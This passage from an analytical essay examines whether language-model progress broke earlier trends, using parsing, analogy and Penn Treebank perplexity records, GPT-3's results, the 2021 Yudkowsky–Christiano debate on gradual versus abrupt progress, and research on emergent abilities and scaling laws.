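Model size mattered less in that comparison. The researchers made the smaller BERT model the same size as GPT, and it averaged 79.6 across eight tasks against GPT's 75.1. A model three times as large averaged another 2.5 points higher. BERT had also trained on more text than GPT, so the 4.5-point difference is not entirely due to its design.

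Parsing allows a cleaner test, because researchers tried the same parser with and without pretraining. *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (2018), by Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein, reports a score of 93.55 for a parser trained only on the Wall Street Journal sentences and 95.13 for one that uses ELMo. Pretraining removed 24% of the parser's errors. Changes to the parser itself helped much less. The parser in *Fast and Accurate Neural CRF Constituency Parsing* (2020) improved on Kitaev and Klein's English score by only 0.16, but gained much more from adding BERT.

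The most direct evidence comes from an experiment with the wrong language. *Multilingual Constituency Parsing with Self-Attention and Pre-Training* (2018) compares English parsers built on different pretrained models, using a separate set of development sentences:

| Pretrained model | Language of pretraining | Parameters | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | Chinese | 110 million | 93.57 |
| BERT, smaller | English | 117 million | 95.32 |
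| BERT, larger | English | 343 million | 95.66 |
| ELMo | English | 107 million | 95.21 |

The first two models have the same design and nearly the same size, but the one pretrained on English scores 1.75 points higher. Tripling the size adds only 0.34 points. ELMo is a recurrent network, yet it does almost as well as the transformer of similar size. The Chinese model may be a slightly unfair comparison because its vocabulary suits English badly, but it scores about the same as parsers with no pretraining. *Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar Parsing on Penn Treebank* (2019) reports scores between 93.4 and 93.8 for such parsers on development sentences, and found that going from 8 layers to 16 made no consistent difference.

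Pretraining clearly helps a parser, but it did not start the break in parsing. The record had already reached 94.7 in 2017, and ELMo raised it by less than half a point. Kitaev and Klein measured their 1.58-point gain against a single parser that used no extra text, while the record belonged to a combination of networks that had used a lot of it. The 2017 methods had already gained much of the same benefit in a clumsier way.

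Named-entity recognition also changed gradually. A network with a pretrained language model scored 91.9 in 2017, ELMo scored 92.2 and BERT scored 92.8. From 2015 to 2018, log error fell about as much as it would have in ten years at the older rate. No single step was large, so this looks like a change of slope.

### Why analogies took longer

The results on analogy questions do not fit a break in 2018. Ushio and colleagues turned each possible answer into a sentence, such as "word is to language as note is to music", and took the sentence most predictable to the model as its answer. BERT scored 32.6%, far below the method from 2004. Choosing its settings using the test questions themselves raised this to only 42.8%. GPT-2 reached 57.8% this way, but both tuned scores are upper limits, not fair scores.

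The record rose again in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports that the model scored 53.7% without examples, 59.1% with one solved example and 65.2% with several. The last score is clearly above the old record, but by the AI Impacts measure it came very late. GPT-3 added 9 points after 16 years, whereas the record had risen by 7 points a year between 2001, when a simple web-search method scored 35.0%, and 2004.

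*RelBERT* (2023) confirms that the older pretrained models needed more than greater size. The researchers tested about 30 language models without giving them examples, and none beat the 2004 method, though some had billions of parameters. Giving Flan-T5, one of the best, a few solved examples lowered its score. But RoBERTa improved from 40.6% to 73.3% when they trained it further to give similar vectors to word pairs with similar relations. The models had apparently learned much of the necessary knowledge in pretraining, but the usual way of querying them did not retrieve it.

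GPT-4 scored either 62.5% or 79.6%, depending on how the researchers worded the question. With the better wording, it was about 13 years ahead of the 2001 to 2020 trend on the log-error scale. With the other wording, it did not beat GPT-3, so the jump is weak evidence of a break in the trend. The questions had also existed for two decades, so some may have been in GPT-4's training data.

The hypothesis about pretraining is partly right. It explains the timing of the break in paraphrase identification and in choosing answer sentences. But in parsing, the record had begun to rise faster before 2018, and in analogies, pretraining helped only after researchers found better ways to use it, so no single date for the break fits all five tasks.

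### Why the famous benchmarks cannot settle it

Most accounts of progress in this period rely on three newer tests. SQuAD, from 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. GLUE, from 2018, combines nine tasks, and SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder ones. Scores on all three rose very fast. Systems passed estimated human performance on GLUE in about a year and on SuperGLUE in less than two.

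But we can't say whether that was faster than before, because these tests have almost no results from before deep learning. The SQuAD paper reported one non-neural result, an F score of 51 from a simple statistical model, which isn't enough to calculate an earlier rate of progress. Neural networks held the record from then on. GLUE began with neural baselines, some of which used ELMo, and SuperGLUE was designed after BERT had come close to the limit of GLUE. Progress on these tests may have been much faster than in earlier years, or it may only show how quickly good systems approach the limit of a new test.

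Parts of GLUE are more useful than its average for tracking progress over time. Its paraphrase task uses the same sentence pairs as the older record, so BERT's score on that task can extend the series Constantin plotted. The GLUE average combines that score with scores on newer tasks, which makes it harder to compare with earlier results.

### How common are sudden bursts?

Choosing five tasks leaves open the possibility that they are unusual. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, examined results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. They grouped the records by shape, using only those with at least five entries over at least a year:

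| Shape of record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Bursts are common, but the 22% doesn't measure how many records broke from a trend, because the program assigned every record to the closest of the three groups without testing whether a burst was larger than the noise. It also compared only shapes, so a record that rose from 90.0 to 90.1 and then to 90.5 could look the same as one that rose from 50 to 55 and then to 75.

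The researchers' measure of single gains has a similar limitation. They divide each gain by the total improvement from the first result to the last:

relative improvement = (new score − previous score) / (last score − first score)

In the question-answering record, this ratio is 0.33 for the 2007 step and 0.18 for RoBERTa in 2020. On the log-error scale, though, the 2020 step is three times as large as the 2007 one. The ratio also changes with every new record, because the last score changes.

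On this measure, gains in language were modest until 2018, and large gains clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language abilities may have improved sharply while many tests still had room to show it. Their suggestion agrees with the paraphrase results and the clean question-answering record. The support is only mild because they describe the clustering as slight, and because the number of benchmarks in their data began to rise only in 2013, so few records cover the years before neural networks.

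Half of the 1,318 language benchmarks in the data also have results from fewer than three dates, too few for the AI Impacts calculation.

### The old tests in 2026

These records are close to the maximum possible score, so a future system could be far better at finding answers yet barely raise them. Papers With Code 2's *Question Answering on TrecQA*, a community list, gives a best score of 0.954, from September 2023, which is barely above the 2020 result. The list does not identify which version of the test was used.

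Mistakes in the answer keys keep even a perfect system from scoring 100. In 2023 Rücker and Akbik corrected 7% of the labels in the CoNLL-2003 data, and leading systems then scored about 97. On the original labels, nearly half of the answers counted as errors had been correct. The 2021 record of 94.6 was therefore closer to the highest achievable score than it looks, and the apparent slowdown afterward is weak evidence about whether systems were still improving. The log-error scale makes this problem worse. If a fifth of the remaining 5% error comes from wrong labels, halving a system's real mistakes lowers its measured error only to 3%, which looks like 0.7 halvings instead of 1.

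Multiple-choice tests can also contain shortcuts. Ushio and colleagues hid one word of each possible answer to the SAT questions, which should make the analogy impossible to judge properly. RoBERTa still scored 38.6%, almost twice the rate of guessing.

Recent studies of analogy have moved to open-ended questions. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), people and six language models completed analogies in their own words, and raters judged how well the relations matched. Most of the models' answers scored higher than people's, with GPT-5-mini furthest ahead, but the scores were almost the same for simple opposites, such as happy and sad. The test has no results from before neural networks, so it can show how good the models have become at analogies but not whether they reached this level sooner than the earlier trend predicted.

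## Was GPT-3 a break or the next point on a line?

The best-known language benchmarks have almost no results from before deep learning, but an older task, predicting the next word of a text, has results for methods ranging from simple word counts to GPT-3. General models such as GPT-3 learn this task first. GPT-3's fluency surprised many people when OpenAI released the model in 2020, and a year later several writers who study AI progress argued over whether the model had broken the trend.

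### Perplexity and the Penn Treebank

The usual score for next-word prediction is perplexity. Suppose that a model reads a test text of *K* words and gives the first word that actually comes next a probability of p₁, the second p₂, and so on. Then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_K)^(1/K)

For example, suppose a model predicts the phrase "the minister left the meeting" one word at a time. After the first "the", it might give "minister" a probability of 1/100, then "left" 1/10, "the" 1/2 and "meeting" 1/5. The product of the inverses is 100 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 10,000, and its fourth root, 10, is the model's score. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. A lower score is better, and a perfect model would score 1.

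In *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011) warn against comparing percentage cuts in perplexity. They prefer entropy, its base-2 logarithm, measured in bits per word. Halving perplexity always lowers entropy by one bit per word, whether perplexity falls from 200 to 100 or from 40 to 20. Models are trained to reduce this same quantity, usually called the loss, so it is also the more natural scale for a trend line.

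Perplexity depends heavily on the text and the vocabulary, so most published scores can't be compared. Scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, can be, because for years researchers trained on the same 930,000 words, tested on the same 82,000 and used the same 10,000-word vocabulary.

| Year | Model | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Best count-based model | 116.6 | 6.87 |
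| 2011 | Single recurrent network | 124.7 | 6.96 |
| 2011 | Recurrent networks mixed with older models | 79.4 | 6.31 |
| 2014 | Large LSTM | 78.4 | 6.29 |
| 2014 | Several LSTMs combined | 68.7 | 6.10 |
| 2016 | Network designed by automated search | 62.4 | 5.96 |
| 2017 | LSTM with improved training | 57.3 | 5.84 |
| 2018 | Record before GPT-2 | 46.5 | 5.54 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.8 | 5.16 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | 4.36 |

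The scores from 2014 to 2017 come from *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), a list that leaves out systems that adapt to the test text as they read it. The 2018 record was presumably set with such adaptation, because the list gives the same system a different score, 53.3.

The arrival of neural networks is easy to see in this record. Mikolov and colleagues cite a score of 118.4 from 2002 for a grammar-based model combined with word counts, so the best score without a neural network had improved by only 0.02 bits in eight years. Their mixture then improved it by 0.55 bits. That result would be about 200 years early by the AI Impacts formula, but this figure isn't credible because the past rate is close to zero and comes from two scores by different teams. The mixture also combined more than 20 recurrent networks with older models. Mixing alone could not have produced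 the gain, though, because the best combination of count-based models in the same study scored only 108.7.

The faster pace also lasted, with the record improving by 0.11 bits a year from 2011 to 2018. So neural networks do seem to have broken the trend in next-word prediction, about five years before they took over translation. Mikolov and colleagues had some evidence that the gains would continue. An earlier survey had found that the advantage of advanced methods over simple counts tended to vanish as the training text grew. But the benefit of adding a recurrent network to a count-based model increased with more text. It reduced entropy by 3.7% with 223,000 words of training text and by 8.7% with 37 million.

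### How much of the record was tuning?

Researchers proposed many new network designs after 2011, but most of the progress up to 2017 did not depend on them. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) lowered the perplexity of an LSTM from 114.5 to 78.4 by applying dropout in a way that suits recurrent networks. This made it practical to use 1,500 units per layer instead of 200, even with little training text.

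Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, then tested whether the newer designs were better. They gave a standard LSTM and two newer networks the same number of parameters (adjustable connections) and had a program search for the best training settings for each. With 24 million parameters, the LSTM did best, scoring 58.3, compared with 59.7 for the automatically designed network and 62.2 for the recurrent highway network. In earlier published results, both newer designs had scored far better than LSTMs.

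Between 2014 and 2017 the best single network improved by 21 points, from 78.4 to 57.3. Melis and colleagues got 20 of those points with a tuned LSTM, a design from 1997. Their network used two techniques that the 2014 LSTM lacked. It scored 63.2 without sharing one set of word vectors between its input and output, and 64.5 without a newer form of dropout. Both are improvements in training, and researchers could have applied them to the old design as soon as they had them.

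Tuning also took a lot of computing power. The program needed about 1,500 trials to find good settings for one LSTM, and searching a regular grid would have taken nearly 8,000. A record that seems to come from a new idea may therefore come partly from running more trials. Small improvements in the record also mean little, because retraining the same network from a different random start changed its perplexity by about 0.4. Melis and colleagues treat only a difference of 1.0 or more as reliable.

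### A test of learning from little text

GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained differently from earlier models, which had learned mainly from the 930,000 words of training text that came with the test. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), over 300,000 times as many, and did not train it on the Penn Treebank.

The effect of this change shows in the scores of GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They compared it with earlier records on tests that come with very different amounts of training text:

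| Test | Words of training text supplied | Earlier record | GPT-2 | GPT-2's lead in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | 46.5 | 35.8 | 0.38 |
| WikiText-2 | 2 million | 39.1 | 18.3 | 1.09 |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 18.3 | 17.5 | 0.07 |
| One Billion Word | almost 1 billion | 21.8 | 42.2 | −0.95 |

The two WikiText tests score models on the same Wikipedia articles and differ only in vocabulary and amount of training text. GPT-2 was well ahead of systems trained on 2 million words but hardly ahead of those trained on 103 million. It was far behind on the largest test, though Radford and colleagues point out that this test shuffles its sentences, so a model cannot use earlier ones as context. Most of GPT-2's lead on small tests therefore reflects how little text the other systems were trained on.

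Model size also mattered. The smallest of the four models in the GPT-2 paper had a perplexity of 65.9 on the Penn Treebank, worse than a recurrent network from 2016, and the second smallest had 47.3, slightly worse than the record. OpenAI also reversed some of the test's unusual formatting before scoring, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-2 would still have held the record without this change.

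### How early was GPT-3?

GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by 0.80 bits. How many years of progress that equals depends on the past rate. In the results below, the first column starts from GPT-2's score and the second from 31.3, which Wang, Li and Smola reached in *Language Models with Transformers* (2019) by adapting BERT to the Penn Treebank. OpenAI left that result out of its comparison because it counted only models that had not trained on the Penn Treebank.

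| Past rate taken from | Years early, compared with GPT-2 | Years early, compared with the BERT system |
|---|---|---|
| All systems since the 2011 mixture | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Single networks since 2011 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Single networks since 2017 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

None of these figures is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. The lower figures use a rate that GPT-2 and the BERT system had already raised by using outside text. There were too few models of that kind before GPT-3 to calculate a separate rate for them. GPT-3's training data may also have included the test text. OpenAI considered this unlikely because the articles predate the modern internet, but later copies of old articles can be online.

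GPT-3 was close to the existing trend when plotted against computing power instead of time. It was unusual because someone paid for that much computing in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that loss falls along a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing cuts the loss by about the same percentage. OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, which extended the known curve to 100 times as much computing with "only a slight (if any) departure" from it.

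### The argument of 2021

In late 2021 these figures became part of a larger dispute about whether AI will become powerful gradually or abruptly. It began with a discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects abrupt change, and Paul Christiano, who expects a faster but mostly continuous build-up. In the comments, the forecaster Matthew Barnett posted a chart of Penn Treebank scores. He granted that GPT-3 was a discontinuity, but thought ordinary progress would have reached the same score in one or two more years. He suggested that OpenAI had perhaps seen a chance to get two years ahead of everyone else by spending heavily.

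Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had long argued that larger models would keep improving, replied that Barnett had given a precise answer to the wrong question. He argued that nobody can tell from a model's perplexity whether it will be able to do arithmetic, write programs or learn a task from a few examples, and that nobody who drew the line in 2018 had used it to predict at what size those abilities would appear. He also denied that trends explain anything. In his view, progress consists of many S-shaped curves, each tracing a method that improves quickly and then stops improving, and the overall line stays straight only if somebody finds the next method in time.

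Barnett's estimate holds up, since it falls within the range in the table above and he claimed only that GPT-3's measured performance had been fairly predictable. He also had evidence that perplexity is more informative than Branwen claimed. In a Google study of chatbots, people rated the answers of models with lower perplexity as more sensible and specific, and the relation was nearly linear.

Branwen's second point is also right, and the Penn Treebank supports it better than his own examples from Go and image recognition. Count-based models hardly improved between 2002 and 2010. Extending their trend in 2010 would have produced a badly wrong forecast, and a forecaster who assumed in 2002 that a new method would arrive on schedule would have waited most of a decade. The record on SAT analogies was flat for even longer. Trend lines can still be useful, but a forecast based on one assumes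 that new methods will keep arriving.

His first point, about abilities, is the hardest to answer. GPT-3's results on LAMBADA are a good example. In this test, a model must supply the last word of a passage, which can be worked out only from the wider context. When OpenAI showed each model some solved examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, the smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points, but GPT-3's rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. The loss of the eight models fell smoothly with size, and that curve doesn't show the size at which examples start to help.

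Other tests in the same paper give a less dramatic impression:

| Test | Previous best | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.0 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 |
| Endings of short stories (StoryCloze) | 91.8 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| Endings of everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 85.6 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
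| Questions from web searches (Natural Questions) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 29.9 |

GPT-3 set a record on two of the five tests and was well behind on the others. The best scores alone show a break on LAMBADA, where doubling the size of the previous record-holder had added just 1.5 points, and no progress on three of the other tests. But most of the previous records belonged to systems trained for the specific task, while GPT-3 did all five with the same network and at most a few dozen examples. No series of benchmarks existed for that kind of generality, so there was no earlier trend for it to break.

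### Milestones and measures

Yudkowsky's objection was broader than Branwen's. He accepted that some measure will nearly always turn out to have been smooth. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. An hour before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could, and this made no difference to anyone. He thought that the program AlphaFold led up to AlphaFold 2 in the same way, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to start replacing laboratory methods. People want to know when such thresholds will arrive, and they can't work that out from a smooth line unless they know where on the line the threshold lies.

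Christiano answered that he was willing to forecast benchmark scores, revenue or any other quantity that Yudkowsky considered important, not only perplexity. He was sceptical of a view whose proponent could not name such a quantity. He said that Yudkowsky should state some surprises in advance if he wanted credit for expecting them.

That demand seems fair, because in hindsight each side can always find support for its view, whether a milestone that came suddenly or a curve that stayed smooth. Some milestones are also bound to look sudden. As Barnett pointed out, any product's revenue goes from nothing to something on the day it goes on sale, so OpenAI's first income from GPT-3 is poor evidence of a break. But Christiano's offer doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection, because someone could forecast a company's revenue without knowing what its next model will be able to do.

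Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question they disagreed on. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Neither forecaster had thought this likely, and the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two.

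Another participant suggested a way to combine the two views. Before computers could beat the best Go players, one could have plotted the programs' ratings and drawn a horizontal line at the level of human professionals. Around the date when the lines crossed, the programs would go from losing almost every game against professionals to winning nearly every one, and the smooth curve would have predicted that jump. This is difficult to do for language models because nobody has drawn most of the horizontal lines.

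*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* had already tried to predict accuracy on familiar benchmarks. It used a formula to predict the loss of future models from their size and training data, then fitted S-shaped curves to estimate benchmark accuracy from loss. Its author thought the curves more likely to underestimate accuracy than to overestimate it. This weakens Branwen's complaint that believers in trend lines make no predictions about tasks, but the method can't forecast abilities for which no test exists yet.

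### Computing power or better methods?

Barnett's suggestion that OpenAI bought its lead can be checked against a much larger set of models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* collected the perplexities of over 200 models from 2012 to 2023, on the Penn Treebank and the two WikiText tests. The researchers began with a standard formula for a model's loss:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of words in the training text, and *E* is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. To represent better methods, they treat a given *N* and *D* as effectively larger each year.

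They found that the computing power needed for a given score halved about every eight months. The preprint gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months, while the published version, which allows for uncertainty about the form of the equation, gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A simpler check on the same data, comparing the computing power used by models with nearly equal scores, suggests a halving time of 12 to 17 months.

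The central estimate is that better methods between 2014 and 2023 would have had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much computing. The computing developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period. Another calculation in the paper attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement to growth in computing, and about 93% for the step from an early transformer in 2018 to GPT-3. These estimates are rough, because developers usually introduced new methods and larger models together, and no model in the data shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. But the shares are consistent with Barnett's account that GPT-3 came mainly from spending much more on computing.

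The same data allow a rough test for a break at the transformer, the design that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. Its estimated advantage over earlier designs is equivalent to 9.6 times the computing power in the published version, with a range of 4.3 to 34.5, and seven times in the preprint. The paper's central estimate is that better methods halved the computing power needed for the same performance every seven and a half months, so a 9.6-fold advantage equals about two years of progress in methods. Computing power was also doubling every six months. Together, these trends increased effective computing by a factor of 9.6 about every eleven months, so a forecaster who tracked only perplexity would have seen the transformer as less than a year of extra progress.

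This agrees with the translation results, where the transformer's lead consisted of several smaller improvements. It could still understate the transformer's importance, because the design made it practical to train much larger models and the formula counts that growth as computing. The transformer's advantage may also increase with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

The main equation assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, so it cannot show a change in that rate. The researchers therefore fitted a second version that lets the rate change at a chosen date, and tried the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every date, markedly so for 2017 but only slightly for the others. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but that their test could easily miss a modest one.

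The 2017 result is weak evidence that the transformer, which appeared that June, broke the trend. The first transformer of the relevant kind in the data is from 2018, and a cutoff at the start of 2018 shows little difference. The models on the faster side of the 2017 cutoff also include that year's well-tuned LSTMs, so better tuning may explain the result just as well. With five cutoff dates to choose from, one of them was also fairly likely to stand out by chance.

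### How smooth progress can look sudden

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly even when loss falls smoothly, partly because many tests give credit only when every part of an answer is right. If an answer has *n* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right, 3 tokens | Whole answer right, 10 tokens |
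|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 27% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 51% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% |

The accuracy per token rises in equal steps, but the accuracy on a whole ten-token answer rises by 11 percentage points over the first two steps combined and by 49 over the last. A researcher who tests three models and gets scores of 0.1%, 1% and 11% might well expect the next one to score 20%, but it will score 60%.

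The large gaps in size between models also make the improvement look more sudden. GPT-3 had 13 times as many parameters as the next largest model in its series. In OpenAI's arithmetic tests, that smaller model added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10% of the time, and GPT-3 did so 80% of the time. Several models of intermediate size might have shown a steady climb. But all-or-nothing scoring can't account for the whole difference. If three digits each had to be right, accuracy per digit would have risen from below 46% to 93%, which is still a large improvement.

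### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "emergent" for such cases, in which larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples, including arithmetic and exam questions, in which accuracy stayed near the level of guessing while computing power grew many times over, and then rose steeply. It also notes that the loss on some of these tasks had been improving all along.

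Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these sudden rises come from the choice of score. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scores. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct choice highest. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would need correcting, the sudden rise became gradual. Testing with more questions also showed that the smaller models scored slightly above zero. The researchers also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

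The paper's argument is convincing for long answers, and it explains the sudden rise in scores without a mysterious change inside the model. It is less reassuring for a forecaster, because someone who wants to use a model for accounts needs the whole sum to be right, and a model that is 80% correct per token is useless for that. Exact match is then the right measure, and its sudden rise is real even if the cause is gradual. Christiano and Yudkowsky could both have cited the paper in their favour.

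Changing how a task is scored does not remove every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted task scores against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. On several tasks, including school mathematics and exam questions, performance stayed at the level of guessing and improved only after the loss fell below a certain value. The pattern remained with scores that give partial credit for probability placed on the right answer. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall for a long time because a model is getting better at things other than these tasks.

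Recent attempts to predict task scores from loss have had mixed success. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models with about 1% of the computing needed for two larger ones. They used the small models to predict the larger models' loss on each task, and then their accuracy from that loss. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by an average of about 7 points on four others.

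Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published results of this kind in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Task scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Later that year Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues reported better forecasts in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted accuracy directly from computing power instead of predicting the loss first, because errors build up in a two-step forecast. All of these methods start from small models that already do somewhat better than guessing, so they have no trend to extend when the small models lack an ability entirely.
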